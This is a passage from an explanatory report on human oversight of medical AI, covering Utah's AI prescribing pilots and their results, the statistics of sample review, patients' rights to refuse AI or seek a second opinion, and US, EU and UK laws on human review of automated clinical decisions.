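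The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. It proposed striking out the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The state now bars participants from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry insurance or insure themselves. A company can answer for its results, as supporters say, but in this case a regulator first had to review its terms of service.

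### The first results

The state published five months of results in May. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the renewals the software recommended. The 97% figure makes the software look somewhat better than it should, because second doctors reviewed only the disagreements and might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first had approved.

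The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, doctors thought the referral was right in 69% of these cases and overcautious in 31%. The state welcomed this caution in a new system. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more cases.

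These doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, which is a serious limit. If the woman with the blood-pressure tablets had used the service and the software had no record of her kidney test, the reviewing doctor could have repeated the software's error. The state has begun an independent review.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who attacked the system found weaknesses. The office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as help at any hour and in several languages. Seven months in, the pilot was still in phase one, so the results show how often doctors agree with the software but not yet what happens when it acts alone.

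### From refills to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah added three pilots, including one for initial acne prescriptions (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026).

August AI's pilot resembles Doctronic's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that August AI's software renews existing prescriptions for stable adults and that its checks include screening for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness treats women with pelvic floor problems such as incontinence or pain after childbirth. Its software assigns diagnosis codes based on a questionnaire, then uses the codes to create a plan of home exercises. At least at first, licensed clinicians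 review the output of August AI's and Expect Fitness's software before patients receive it.

Nolla Health's software goes further, because it diagnoses acne and prescribes for patients who have no prescription yet. It scores the acne from photographs of the face at five angles and can prescribe only creams and gels from a short list. The state's "hard stops" require the software to block or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne, among others.

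In Nolla's first stage, two Utah-licensed doctors independently review every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the software sends prescriptions directly, and doctors review all of them each week afterwards. In the third, doctors review at least 10% each month, plus every case with a reported injury or a clinical disagreement. To advance, Nolla must get the state's approval and show over hundreds of cases that its software and the doctors agree at least 95% of the time and that the software has missed no hard stops. A severe injury or critical system failure would pause the automated route and bring back doctors' review of every case.

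The threshold is lower than the one for Legion Health, whose software renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs in another Utah pilot. Legion must exceed 98% agreement in its first 250 cases and reach 99% in the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. A lower threshold for Nolla may be reasonable, since a poor choice of acne cream usually does less harm than a mistake with a psychiatric drug.

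Critics had predicted that the refill pilot would lead to broader uses. In Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, calls the pilot a "slippery slope" that might lead to diagnostic tests. In April, officials had reassured the medical board that Doctronic's software could not start new prescriptions, but less than six months later they allowed Nolla's software to do so. Nolla has a separate agreement, however, with a different drug list and a stricter first stage. Whether allowing new prescriptions was a mistake depends on how the acne patients fare, and the October pilots are too new to have published results.

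### What a sample can find

In the final stage of these pilots, doctors check a sample of the prescriptions. Suppose 1 prescription in 200 is wrong and a doctor checks 100 out of 1,000 at random. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.995^100, or about 61%, so the doctor has about a 39% chance of reading at least one error. If doctors notice half of the errors they read, the chance of catching one drops to about 22%. Doctronic's agreement allows a sample as small as 5%, which is 50 of the 1,000 prescriptions. With a sample that size, even a doctor who notices every error has only about a 22% chance of catching one.

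The chance of finding an error grows as more prescriptions are sampled. If the service issues 1,000 prescriptions every month, a doctor who notices every error in the sample has about a 95% chance of finding at least one within six months. By then, about 30 wrong prescriptions will have gone out. Defenders of later review should acknowledge that sampling does little for those 30 patients. It can protect later patients, because software often repeats a mistake in similar cases and finding one error can lead to a correction.

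Rare harms are harder to rule out. If 500 cases show no serious harm, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, because at that rate 500 cases would all be harmless about one time in twenty. After 250 cases without harm, the rate could be about 1.2%. Over 100,000 refills, a rate of 0.6% would mean 600 people harmed.

Nolla's "no missed hard stops" has a similar weakness, because it depends only on the patients the software should have stopped. If there are only 30 such patients among several hundred, the software could catch all 30 and still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

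Supporters can fairly reply that doctors' rare errors are hard to count for the same reason. That is a reason to measure both, but it doesn't show that the software is as safe. Utah has a better answer, which is to limit what it tests and require more evidence where mistakes would be worse and harder to undo. Acne cream is a sensible place to start because a mistake would probably do little lasting harm.

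### Signs outside the task

A professional sometimes notices a problem that nobody asked about. LumineticsCore checks for diabetic eye disease, but an eye doctor might also spot glaucoma. A dermatologist treating acne might see a suspicious mole. Drug Topics quotes the objection that a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, but Doctronic's software can't.

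In the eye trial, most of the young people who did not get the automated exam had no eye exam at all, so no eye doctor was there to notice anything else. For them, a narrow exam was a clear gain. This argument is weaker for a patient who would otherwise have seen her doctor. Utah limits the number of refills before a patient must see a clinician, so a clinician may still find an unexpected problem, though later than if one had handled every refill.

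The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, the area Doctronic works in. The office says the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the office itself considers kidney tests relevant, and chlorthalidone, for which it now wants a recent blood test on file.

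The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full record or provide a video visit, but feared this would exclude people who have no regular doctor or who decline the visit. It recommended that Doctronic offer both options and record the reason when a patient refuses. This keeps the service open to people who have nowhere else to go, but it also lets the patient with the unread kidney test decline because she feels fine.

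### Companies that test their own products

Doctronic's best-known figure comes from its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the software's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases. The top diagnosis matched in 81%. The study, whose authors included Pavelle and Oskowitz, didn't test refills for long-term conditions. Oskowitz has called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but no figure from the pilot supports this. Michael Abràmoff, the founder of the company that makes LumineticsCore, is likewise an author of both eye studies.

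A study can still be sound when the product's maker is involved. The eye trials had targets or comparison groups that could have shown the company's system performing poorly, but Doctronic's early figures lack such a check. Utah says it verifies the key numbers in companies' reports, and it will send new proposals to outside evaluators. For Nolla, independent auditors will examine decision records and try to make the safeguards fail. These measures are a good answer to concerns about company involvement if the state publishes the auditors' findings, including any failures.

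### A licence for the software

Utah suspends its rules for one company at a time, whereas the Cicero Institute proposes a permanent licence for companies whose AI provides care. A new company would normally spend two years in a sandbox, then have to perform at least as well as a reasonably careful clinician in the same field. It would need malpractice insurance and a doctor as medical director. Like a human clinician, it would owe each patient a professional duty, which answers the worry that nobody would be responsible.

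Other parts of the act favour the companies. While a company is in the sandbox, the state would cap what patients can recover for pain and other non-financial harm, except in cases such as gross negligence. If officials missed their deadline for a decision, the company could get a temporary licence by swearing that it met the minimum requirements. New rules that materially restrict AI services would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board and substantial evidence of a risk to patients. The institute wants to stop professions from using safety rules to protect their income, which is a reasonable concern. It also says it wants to give investors certainty.

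The act would presume that an AI service is allowed unless someone uses data to identify a specific risk. In Utah's pilots, a company must meet its benchmarks before it can move to lighter review. A few hundred cases can easily fail to reveal a rare harm, and under the act that lack of evidence would favour the company. Utah's approach puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the data, though it will delay some useful services.

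In its summary, the institute promises to preserve a patient's right to human review. For software that works under a clinician's supervision, the act would require the company to tell patients that they can request this review, possibly at extra cost. For fully autonomous services, the company would only have to tell patients that they may seek care from a human clinician of their choice, even in a county without doctors.

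## The view that the patient or student should decide

Some people think patients and students should choose for themselves whether a person is involved in an automated decision. A rule that a doctor must approve every refill, or that tested software may issue them, makes that choice for all patients at once. Patients and students bear most of the consequences of a bad decision, and they may care about things a regulator doesn't measure, such as privacy, speed or talking to someone they know.

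### A right to refuse

Thomas Ploug, a Danish philosopher, and Søren Holm, a Danish doctor and philosopher, proposed in 2020 that patients should have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They argue first that the best treatment often depends on what the patient values, which a doctor helps her work out. In the lecture *AI in medicine*, Holm (2024) adds that most AI advice rests on a fixed ranking of interests, so a patient whose doctor relies on it may never hear of the option she would have preferred. Ploug and Holm also argue that AI systems can be biased and hard to explain, which makes their advice harder for the patient to judge. Finally, they argue that citizens may reasonably worry about what medical AI will do to society, and should be free to act on that worry when they are patients.

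Under the proposed right, a patient could insist that doctors make the diagnosis and plan the treatment themselves, but she couldn't refuse every machine that uses AI.

Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, treat the political premise as the best justification. Better software would also weaken it least, since a person can object even to a perfectly accurate system. But Ploug and Holm protect only rational worries that the patient could defend to other citizens, and a busy clinic cannot examine her politics. It seems simpler to let a competent adult refuse without a good reason, as she may refuse an operation. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* points out that UK patients can already refuse treatment for any reason, although it is less clear that they could stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their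 samples.

### A right to a second opinion

Ploug and Holm came to think that refusal protects patients poorly. Refusing may let a patient avoid a wrong diagnosis, but it gives her no way to get one corrected, and she loses the software's benefits. She will also feel more pressure to accept the software as it improves. They therefore propose a right to a second opinion, which the health system would have a duty to arrange.

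Their argument has five premises. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm. AI will inevitably harm some patients through inaccurate or biased decisions. Consent and refusal protect patients less effectively than a second opinion would. A second opinion protects against some of this harm. There is no compelling reason against introducing a right to a second opinion.

Doctors make mistakes too, so Ploug and Holm have to explain why AI is different. They say a doctor can give reasons and adapt them to a frightened or confused patient, and they expect software to learn this much later than diagnosis. Doctors may also come to rely on the software and lose skill, and a doctor's involvement would then protect patients less than it appears to. A patient can ask a doctor to reconsider, but a fixed model given the same data will repeat its error. Some current chatbots vary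 their answers from one run to the next, but running the same system twice doesn't provide an independent opinion.

Ploug and Holm think the second opinion could come from another AI system if its model is substantially independent, and that patients may eventually get only AI second opinions. This is the weakest part of their argument, because a second system can repeat the first one's mistake. If a different company's software checks the woman's blood-pressure refill using the same pharmacy record, it will also miss her kidney test, because the fault is in the data. Two scoring engines trained on similar essays might both give 2 out of 5 to the essay with the unusual order. Ploug and Holm acknowledge that researchers still need to work out what makes an AI opinion independent. For a refill, at least, the second system would need access to other records.

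The premise that there is no compelling reason against the right also depends on cost, and the argument leaves open when an insurer or health service should pay.

### Four different claims

"The patient should decide" can mean that she should be told about the system, be able to refuse it, have a person reconsider its decision, or have a person decide from the start.

Telling patients about the software is the easiest step. In *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, Yu (2026) wants patients to know which decisions the software can influence and which remain with people. Holm would also let them ask what data it used. Knowing this could help the woman with the blood-pressure tablets. A notice that "AI helps with refills" gives her no reason to mention her hospital test, but she might mention it if the notice read "we have not seen your hospital results".

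Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of refusal in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*. A patient may want the clinic to keep the system away from her and her data, or she may want it to provide staff who can do the work another way. They consider the case for the first request stronger, especially when privacy is at risk or when software largely determines an important decision. They doubt that a patient may control every aid her doctor uses to think, but they compare AI to a trainee surgeon, whose role in an operation patients have an interest in knowing about. If patients have only the right to refuse, a clinic can respect a refusal without offering another way to get, for example, a prescription refill.

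Reconsideration requires a person who can look at the evidence again and change the result. Like later review, it helps less when the result is hard to undo.

The most demanding claim is that the patient or student should have a person from the start. Holm's "human only" care requires more than human contact, because a doctor who deals with the patient directly may still use software. Temsah and colleagues argue that a hospital has no general duty to run a complete second service without AI, since other patients need the same staff and money.

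Ploug, Holm and three colleagues later drew up a list of patient rights, which the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare* summarises. The list includes rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, to seek a second opinion, and to refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without consent. A clinic could honour all of these rights without giving the patient access to a person from the start.

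### What makes the choice real

Holm distinguishes liberty, the range of options a person has, from autonomy, the freedom to choose among them. A clinic that offers only software restricts a patient's liberty even if nobody pressures her to accept it. A respondent to the pilot survey *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* likewise said that a right to say no needs an "equally available option".

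The wait for a person should be comparable to the wait for the software. No clinician can match software that answers at once, so a sensible test is whether waiting for a clinician would harm the patient or make her miss a deadline.

Price matters for the same reason. Texas's $50 rescore fee can deter families that can't risk losing the money. The Cicero Institute's model bill would let companies charge extra for human review, making that review easiest to get for patients who can already afford a doctor.

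People should not be penalized for asking for a human decision. Temsah and colleagues say that refusal must not lead to coercion or worse care, but that clinicians should warn patients about real consequences, such as a slower review. A clinic can truthfully tell a patient that a doctor will take longer, but it shouldn't move her to the back of the queue for asking.

The default option can determine whether a patient gets software or a clinician without anyone noticing. Ploug and Holm cite their earlier work on habitual consent, which people give without thinking because it gets them what they want. If the refill screen opens on the software and puts the clinician option three menus down, few patients will find it. A fairer screen would show both options together, with their waits and prices, and let patients change their minds later.

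### A three-week queue

The woman with the blood-pressure tablets has a week's supply left. Suppose the system can renew her prescription tonight, but no clinician is free for three weeks. If she insists on a person, she will go two weeks without her tablets. The clinic could truthfully record that she consented to the software, but she would have had little choice.

One remedy is for a pharmacist or covering clinician to give her another two weeks' tablets before the renewal is decided, so that she can wait for the appointment without a gap. Someone could then find the kidney test after about three weeks. If she took the automated 90-day renewal and nobody looked before it ran out, that would take more than three months.

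The queue also depends on what other patients choose. Suppose clinicians handle 20 refills a week and 60 people are waiting. If 40 of them choose the software, the other 20 can see a clinician within a week, about when her tablets run out. But if the clinic then cuts the clinicians' refill hours by two-thirds, they will handle fewer than seven a week and the wait will return to three weeks. A clinic that offers a choice therefore has to protect some staff time for patients who choose a clinician.

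### Children

Parents normally decide for young children, and teenagers gain a say as they mature. In England, a child under 16 can consent to treatment if she understands enough about what it involves. Yu notes that teenagers may welcome AI when their parents don't, so a right to refuse AI needs a rule for who decides when they disagree.

Ploug and Holm's political premise is little help when a parent decides for a child. An adult may accept a slower or less accurate diagnosis for herself because of her views about society, but a parent who does this for a child risks the child's health. The child's interests are a better guide. If an automated eye exam is the only one a child with diabetes is likely to get, doubt about whether anyone tested the system on children is a good reason to refuse it, but a general dislike of AI is not.

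### Patients in crisis

A stroke team shouldn't stop to explain its scanning software, and an unconscious or delirious patient can't ask for a human. Yu accepts exceptions for emergencies and expects relatives or other representatives to decide for some patients. It would be safer to assign a person by default to anyone who can't ask for one, unless finding someone would delay urgent treatment.

Some patients who are able to choose would rather not. Jensen and Bjerring (2026), in *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, note that patients in an acute crisis may prefer clinicians to take responsibility. Their main example is Danish breast screening, where AI increasingly acts as the first of two readers of each mammogram. Its reading counts as much as a radiologist's, and the human second reader can't overrule it alone. They argue that this is accepted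 in clinical practice partly because radiologists are scarce and partly because of the emotional strain of screening for cancer. But they rely on policy and press documents, which are evidence of what institutions accept rather than what the women would have chosen.

### Students who depend on the marker

A student who asks her teacher to mark an essay by hand tells him that she distrusts his tool. He could hold this against her when he marks her next essay, or if he writes her reference. Swanson's students found it easy to say the AI was wrong, but asking a teacher to give up the tool altogether is harder. A school could reduce the risk to the student by offering the choice to the whole class before marking begins, or by sending requests to another teacher.

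In competitive exams, a student's choice of marker also affects other students. If conventional essays score higher with the scoring engine and original ones score higher with human examiners, well-advised students will pick whichever marker suits them, and their marks will no longer be comparable. Giving everyone a right to reconsideration on the same terms avoids most of this problem, so it suits exams better than letting students choose the marker at the start.

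### People who would choose the software

A patient may prefer a reliable program to an exhausted doctor. Ploug and Holm argue that patients should have a right to be offered a fully automated decision if it is likely to produce a better outcome, even if no doctor can explain it. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* goes further and describes a duty to permit and invest in medical AI, but only where it improves efficiency, access or outcomes.

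This view conflicts with requiring a doctor to approve every refill, because that rule would overrule a patient who understood the risks and wanted the software. But the view doesn't entitle her to an untested product. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that consent is valid in English law only if it is informed and voluntary. Nobody can properly inform a patient about a system whose error rate is unknown.

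A student's preference carries less weight when the choice affects what she learns. She might choose a tutoring program because it gives her the answers sooner, and a teacher would have good reason to say no.

### A right that few can use

Critics reply that rights like these mostly protect people who are already confident and well informed. Yu warns that the patients who would benefit most from such rights are the least able to use them. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Between AI law and patient reality*, 22% to 58% of EU citizens report difficulty understanding health information. A participant in the PEG-AI survey shared Pelled's fear that consent would shift responsibility to patients.

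Ploug and Holm can partly answer this objection. They consider safety regulation necessary and want individual rights in addition to it. A successful challenge can also help people who never complained. If an examiner finds that the scoring engine marked down an unusual essay, the exam board can look for others like it. The other students benefit only if someone traces the cause and corrects their results too.

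The human option may also get worse over time. Another PEG-AI respondent asked what refusing AI would mean once staff had lost the skill to read scans without it. Keeping enough staff practised at reading scans costs money even in years when few patients ask for a human reader, and patients who are content with the software will help pay for it.

### Where the four views part

Argument alone won't settle which of these views is right. The law already limits the choice in some cases. GDPR Article 22 restricts some decisions that software makes alone, and California requires certain AI-written medical messages to explain how to reach a human. People who want a professional to approve each decision rely on reviewers to catch errors, while those who would let software act alone rely on testing and sampling. Either way, someone has to notice and report wrong or incomplete records, which a patient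 choosing for herself can seldom do.

The case for human contact is stronger if a relationship with a clinician or teacher improves health or learning. The case for letting patients and students choose depends on how much their wishes differ. If nearly everyone wanted a person involved in the same few tasks, a general rule would serve them about as well, and they wouldn't have to ask.

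## What the law requires in health care

Few health laws require a person to take part in every exchange between software and a patient. Some require clinics to tell patients when software wrote a message, others require a clinician to review certain decisions, and a handful reserve an activity for licensed people. European law mostly requires that someone be able to intervene. Negligence law also applies, but courts have hardly begun to apply it to AI.

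### A message nobody has read

Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has applied to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. The statute, reproduced on FindLaw, requires these messages to include a disclaimer that AI generated them and clear instructions for reaching a person. The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter or email, stay on screen throughout an online chat, and be given at the start and end of a phone call. Bills and appointment messages don't need one.

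A clinic can leave out the disclaimer and the instructions if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The Medical Board of California (2024) listed this exemption among the amendments legislators made to the bill.

Suppose the woman with the blood-pressure tablets has another blood test, and her potassium is 6.2, above the usual upper limit of about 5. High potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm before it causes any symptoms, and some blood-pressure drugs raise it, especially in people whose kidneys work poorly. The clinic's software sends her a message that describes her potassium as "a little high", suggests fewer bananas, and schedules a repeat test for her next visit. A doctor would probably have phoned her that day. The message complies with AB 3030 if it has a disclaimer at the top and a phone number, even though nobody at the clinic has read it.

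In effect she has a human on request, but the message has just given her no reason to ask for one.

If a nurse opens the message, misses the number and presses send, the clinic may leave out the disclaimer and the phone number because a licensed person has reviewed the message. AB 3030 doesn't define "reviewed". The exemption sensibly gives clinics a reason to have someone read their messages, but it also means that a patient gets less warning when a message is read carelessly than when nobody reads it.

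### Review by a clinician

Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, lets health care practitioners use AI to help with a diagnosis or course of treatment if they act within the scope of their licence, review all records created with AI in line with the state medical board's standards, and tell patients that they use it in diagnosis. The state can seek a penalty of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and more for a deliberate one.

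The enacted text of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* sets no time for the review, although people often describe it as a rule of prior review. The bill that the Legislature first considered would have required practitioners to check the AI's information for accuracy before entering it in the patient's record. Under the final wording, a doctor who reads the AI's notes at the end of the day may well comply, even if the patient left with a prescription at noon, unless the board's standards demand more.

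The duty also covers only records that AI created. A doctor in Texas would have to read the refill system's summary, but SB 1188 wouldn't require her to look for the hospital's kidney test, which AI didn't create. The ordinary standard of care might still require it.

The rules are stricter when an insurer uses software to decide whether to pay for care. California's SB 1120, signed in 2024, bars health plans and insurers from letting software decide whether care is medically necessary. BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024) reported that a licensed physician or other licensed health professional must make that decision. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial that is based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and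 may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Neither law requires the reviewer to speak to the patient.

Arizona's rule applies to denials because a wrong denial can deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. With a prescription refill, the dangerous mistake may be approving it. If a state copied Arizona's rule for prescriptions, software could approve refills but only a person could refuse them, so the woman's 90-day supply would go through without human review.

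### Acts reserved for licensed people

Illinois comes closest to requiring human contact. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. A therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but needs the client's written consent if the AI records or transcribes the session. The therapist may also have AI draft a treatment plan, then review and approve it. The therapist may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or communicate with clients therapeutically. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

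The act's scope depends largely on what counts as therapy. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials, and people can still confide in a general chatbot that is not offered as a therapist.

California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903, in 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required licensed professionals to approve AI-generated diagnoses and treatment plans, and banned direct psychotherapeutic communication by AI unless the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the product. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), Newsom thought the bill's definitions were broad enough to harm legitimate clinical tools not meant to replace psychotherapy.

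In the rest of medicine, older licensing laws already reserve central acts such as diagnosis and treatment for licensed people. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that only a licensed natural person may practise medicine in the state, so AI may not do either. A prescription requires an appropriate prior examination and a medical reason, but the doctor doesn't have to meet the patient or talk to her in real time if remote care meets the standard of care in her case. A doctor in California can therefore approve a refill after reading the patient's answers to a questionnaire, but software cannot issue one alone. Utah had to suspend parts of its own prescribing law to let software do so in its pilots.

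### How AB 1979 changed

AB 1979, one of the two California bills the nurses' union sponsored, began as a broad ban. The version of 9 April 2026 would have stopped hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI "to replace the use of professional judgment", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026). Groups representing hospitals, insurers and doctors opposed it. Critics said it didn't distinguish AI that informs a decision from AI that makes one.

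Two weeks later, legislators replaced the ban with two duties. A clinic would have to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on the software's output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgement when reviewing and approving any decision based on it. The Medical Board of California noted that "clinical decision" included assessing patients and educating them about their health problems. With the term defined so broadly, the duties would have come close to requiring prior review of everything from the refill to the potassium message.

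Then the state senate weakened both duties. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that in June "exercises independent professional judgment" became "retains the ability to exercise" it. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the July version dropped the rule against decisions based solely on software and required clinics only to take "reasonable steps" to protect the professional's judgement.

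Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Holland & Knight sum it up as "The Clinician Makes the Final Call", which fits the April version better than the one he signed. A doctor retains the ability to exercise her judgement even if she never presses her override button, but arguably not if she has only four seconds for each case. A licensing board or court will have to decide what steps are reasonable.

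The second part of the final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), has more force. A clinic may not use AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. That should rule out unsupervised renewals like those Utah plans. But this part reserves no new functions, so its reach depends on existing licensing laws.

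AB 1979 may also apply to the potassium message. It exempts communication that doesn't involve professional judgement, such as an automatic notice that a health record has changed, so "You have a new test result" is clearly exempt. Telling a patient that a potassium of 6.2 can wait until her next visit looks like a clinical judgement. If it is, AB 1979 forbids a message that AB 3030 allows with a disclaimer. A clinic could reply that AB 3030 implies that clinics may send clinical messages nobody has read beforehand. No court has considered the conflict because AB 1979 isn't yet in force.

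AB 1979 requires a company that offers a health chatbot directly to the public to protect users' medical information as a health care provider must. It treats the company as a provider only for that purpose, so the company doesn't have to employ a clinician to supervise the chatbot's conversations.

### The vetoed right to override

AB 2575, the union's other bill, was also narrowed before it reached the governor. In March, its aims included telling both patients and health workers when AI was in use, according to the California Nurses Association's fact sheet *A.B. 2575* (2026). The union's May fact sheet mentioned only workers. The April version required a written notice for anyone using or viewing the system's outputs, according to an analysis by the Medical Board of California. The bill that reached Newsom had no notice requirement.

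The ban on retaliation and the limit on blaming the worker in court remained. The ban covered only punishment based solely on a worker's decision to override or rely on the software. A hospital policy requiring nurses always to accept the output would not have excused such punishment.

The California Hospital Association and its allies argued that AB 2575 would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override the software without supervision. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine*, the association's David Simon feared that a clinician whose override harmed a patient would face no consequences. The bill's author, Liz Ortega, answered that clinicians would still have to follow the standard of care. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), supports her because it kept that duty. Under that text, a finding of retaliation would also not have decided a malpractice claim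 or a disciplinary case.

Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed AB 1979. Holland & Knight report that he called the "solely based on" test impractical and said the state's labour commissioner, who would have enforced it, lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The first objection is reasonable, because an employer can nearly always point to a second reason for disciplining someone. But that would have made the protection weak, which was not what the hospitals feared. The bill said the commissioner need not decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, but it's hard to see how anyone could tell retaliation from fair discipline without forming a view on that.

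Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that the unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had campaigned for. Newsom vetoed the other two, both of which would have protected health workers.

### Decisions by software alone in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Software that refuses to renew a heart drug probably makes such a decision, and perhaps software that renews one it should have stopped does too. A chatbot that explains a leaflet probably does not.

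Having someone click "approve" doesn't take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In guidance from 2018, which doesn't bind courts, the EU's data protection authorities asked for meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses health data, Article 22 also requires either the person's explicit consent or a law that permits this use for reasons of substantial public interest. So an online clinic in France couldn't automate a refill merely because the patient had signed up for the service. It would normally need her explicit consent to this use of her health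 data.

If the clinic relies on a contract or the patient's consent, she has the right to obtain human intervention, to give her point of view and to contest the decision. Here too, a person steps in only if she asks, usually after the software has decided. If she withholds consent, the clinic can't leave the decision to software alone, but a doctor may still use the software and approve the result without speaking to her. Article 22 can ensure that a person considers her case, but it doesn't entitle her to meet that person.

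The EU's Court of Justice widened Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored a woman's likelihood of repaying a debt, and a bank that received the score refused her a loan. Although the bank had the last word, the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

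Many clinical tools work in a similar way. A company's software scores a patient's risk, and hospital staff decide what to do. If the staff follow the score almost every time, a patient could argue that the software had made the decision and that Article 22 applied to its maker. The hospital would reply that a nurse at the bedside knows far more about the patient than a loan officer knows about a borrower. The court didn't say how much reliance is too much, and its ruling hasn't been tested on clinical scores.

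The UK inherited Article 22 and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. For most personal data, an organisation may now let software make significant decisions alone if it informs the person, lets them respond to and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. The act keeps a stricter rule for health data, which requires either the patient's explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. It also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which puts into statute roughly what the 2018 guidance said. A patient in Leeds therefore has much the same protection over an automated refill as before.

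### What the EU AI Act asks of makers and hospitals

Article 22 concerns decisions about individuals, whereas the EU AI Act mainly regulates AI systems. The Act's rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems. In health care, these include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval, and systems for certain listed uses, such as triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public health services. A program that only types up a visit usually falls outside both groups. A refill system that judges whether a patient can safely stay on a drug would probably count as a medical device.

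The duties aren't in force yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices.

Article 14 is mostly about design. The maker must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseer must be able to:

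- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led to a correction
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The maker of the refill system would have to make clear that it reads only pharmacy records, and give the clinic a way to cancel a renewal. Nobody would have to look at each renewal. A pharmacist might supervise 400 a day on a screen that highlights unusual ones. The article doesn't rule this out in general, but oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a regulator could find this arrangement inadequate for a dangerous drug.

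Article 14 does not require people to review each diagnosis or prescription individually, though its drafters could have included such a rule. They did so for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, where two competent people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

Under Article 26, the deployer, here the hospital or clinic, must use the system according to the maker's instructions, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. For the listed uses, it must also tell people that the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

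The requirement of "support" could matter most. A hospital that gives one nurse 400 renewals on top of her other work has named an overseer, but it would struggle to show that it has supported her. Article 26 sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases, so inspectors and courts will have to work out the limit. Both Article 26 and Article 14 allow the overseer to be someone who monitors the system as a whole and never deals with a patient.

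### Negligence

A clinic can comply with all of these laws and still fall below the standard of care. There is no settled case law on clinicians who use current AI systems, so lawyers have to reason from cases about other tools and habits.

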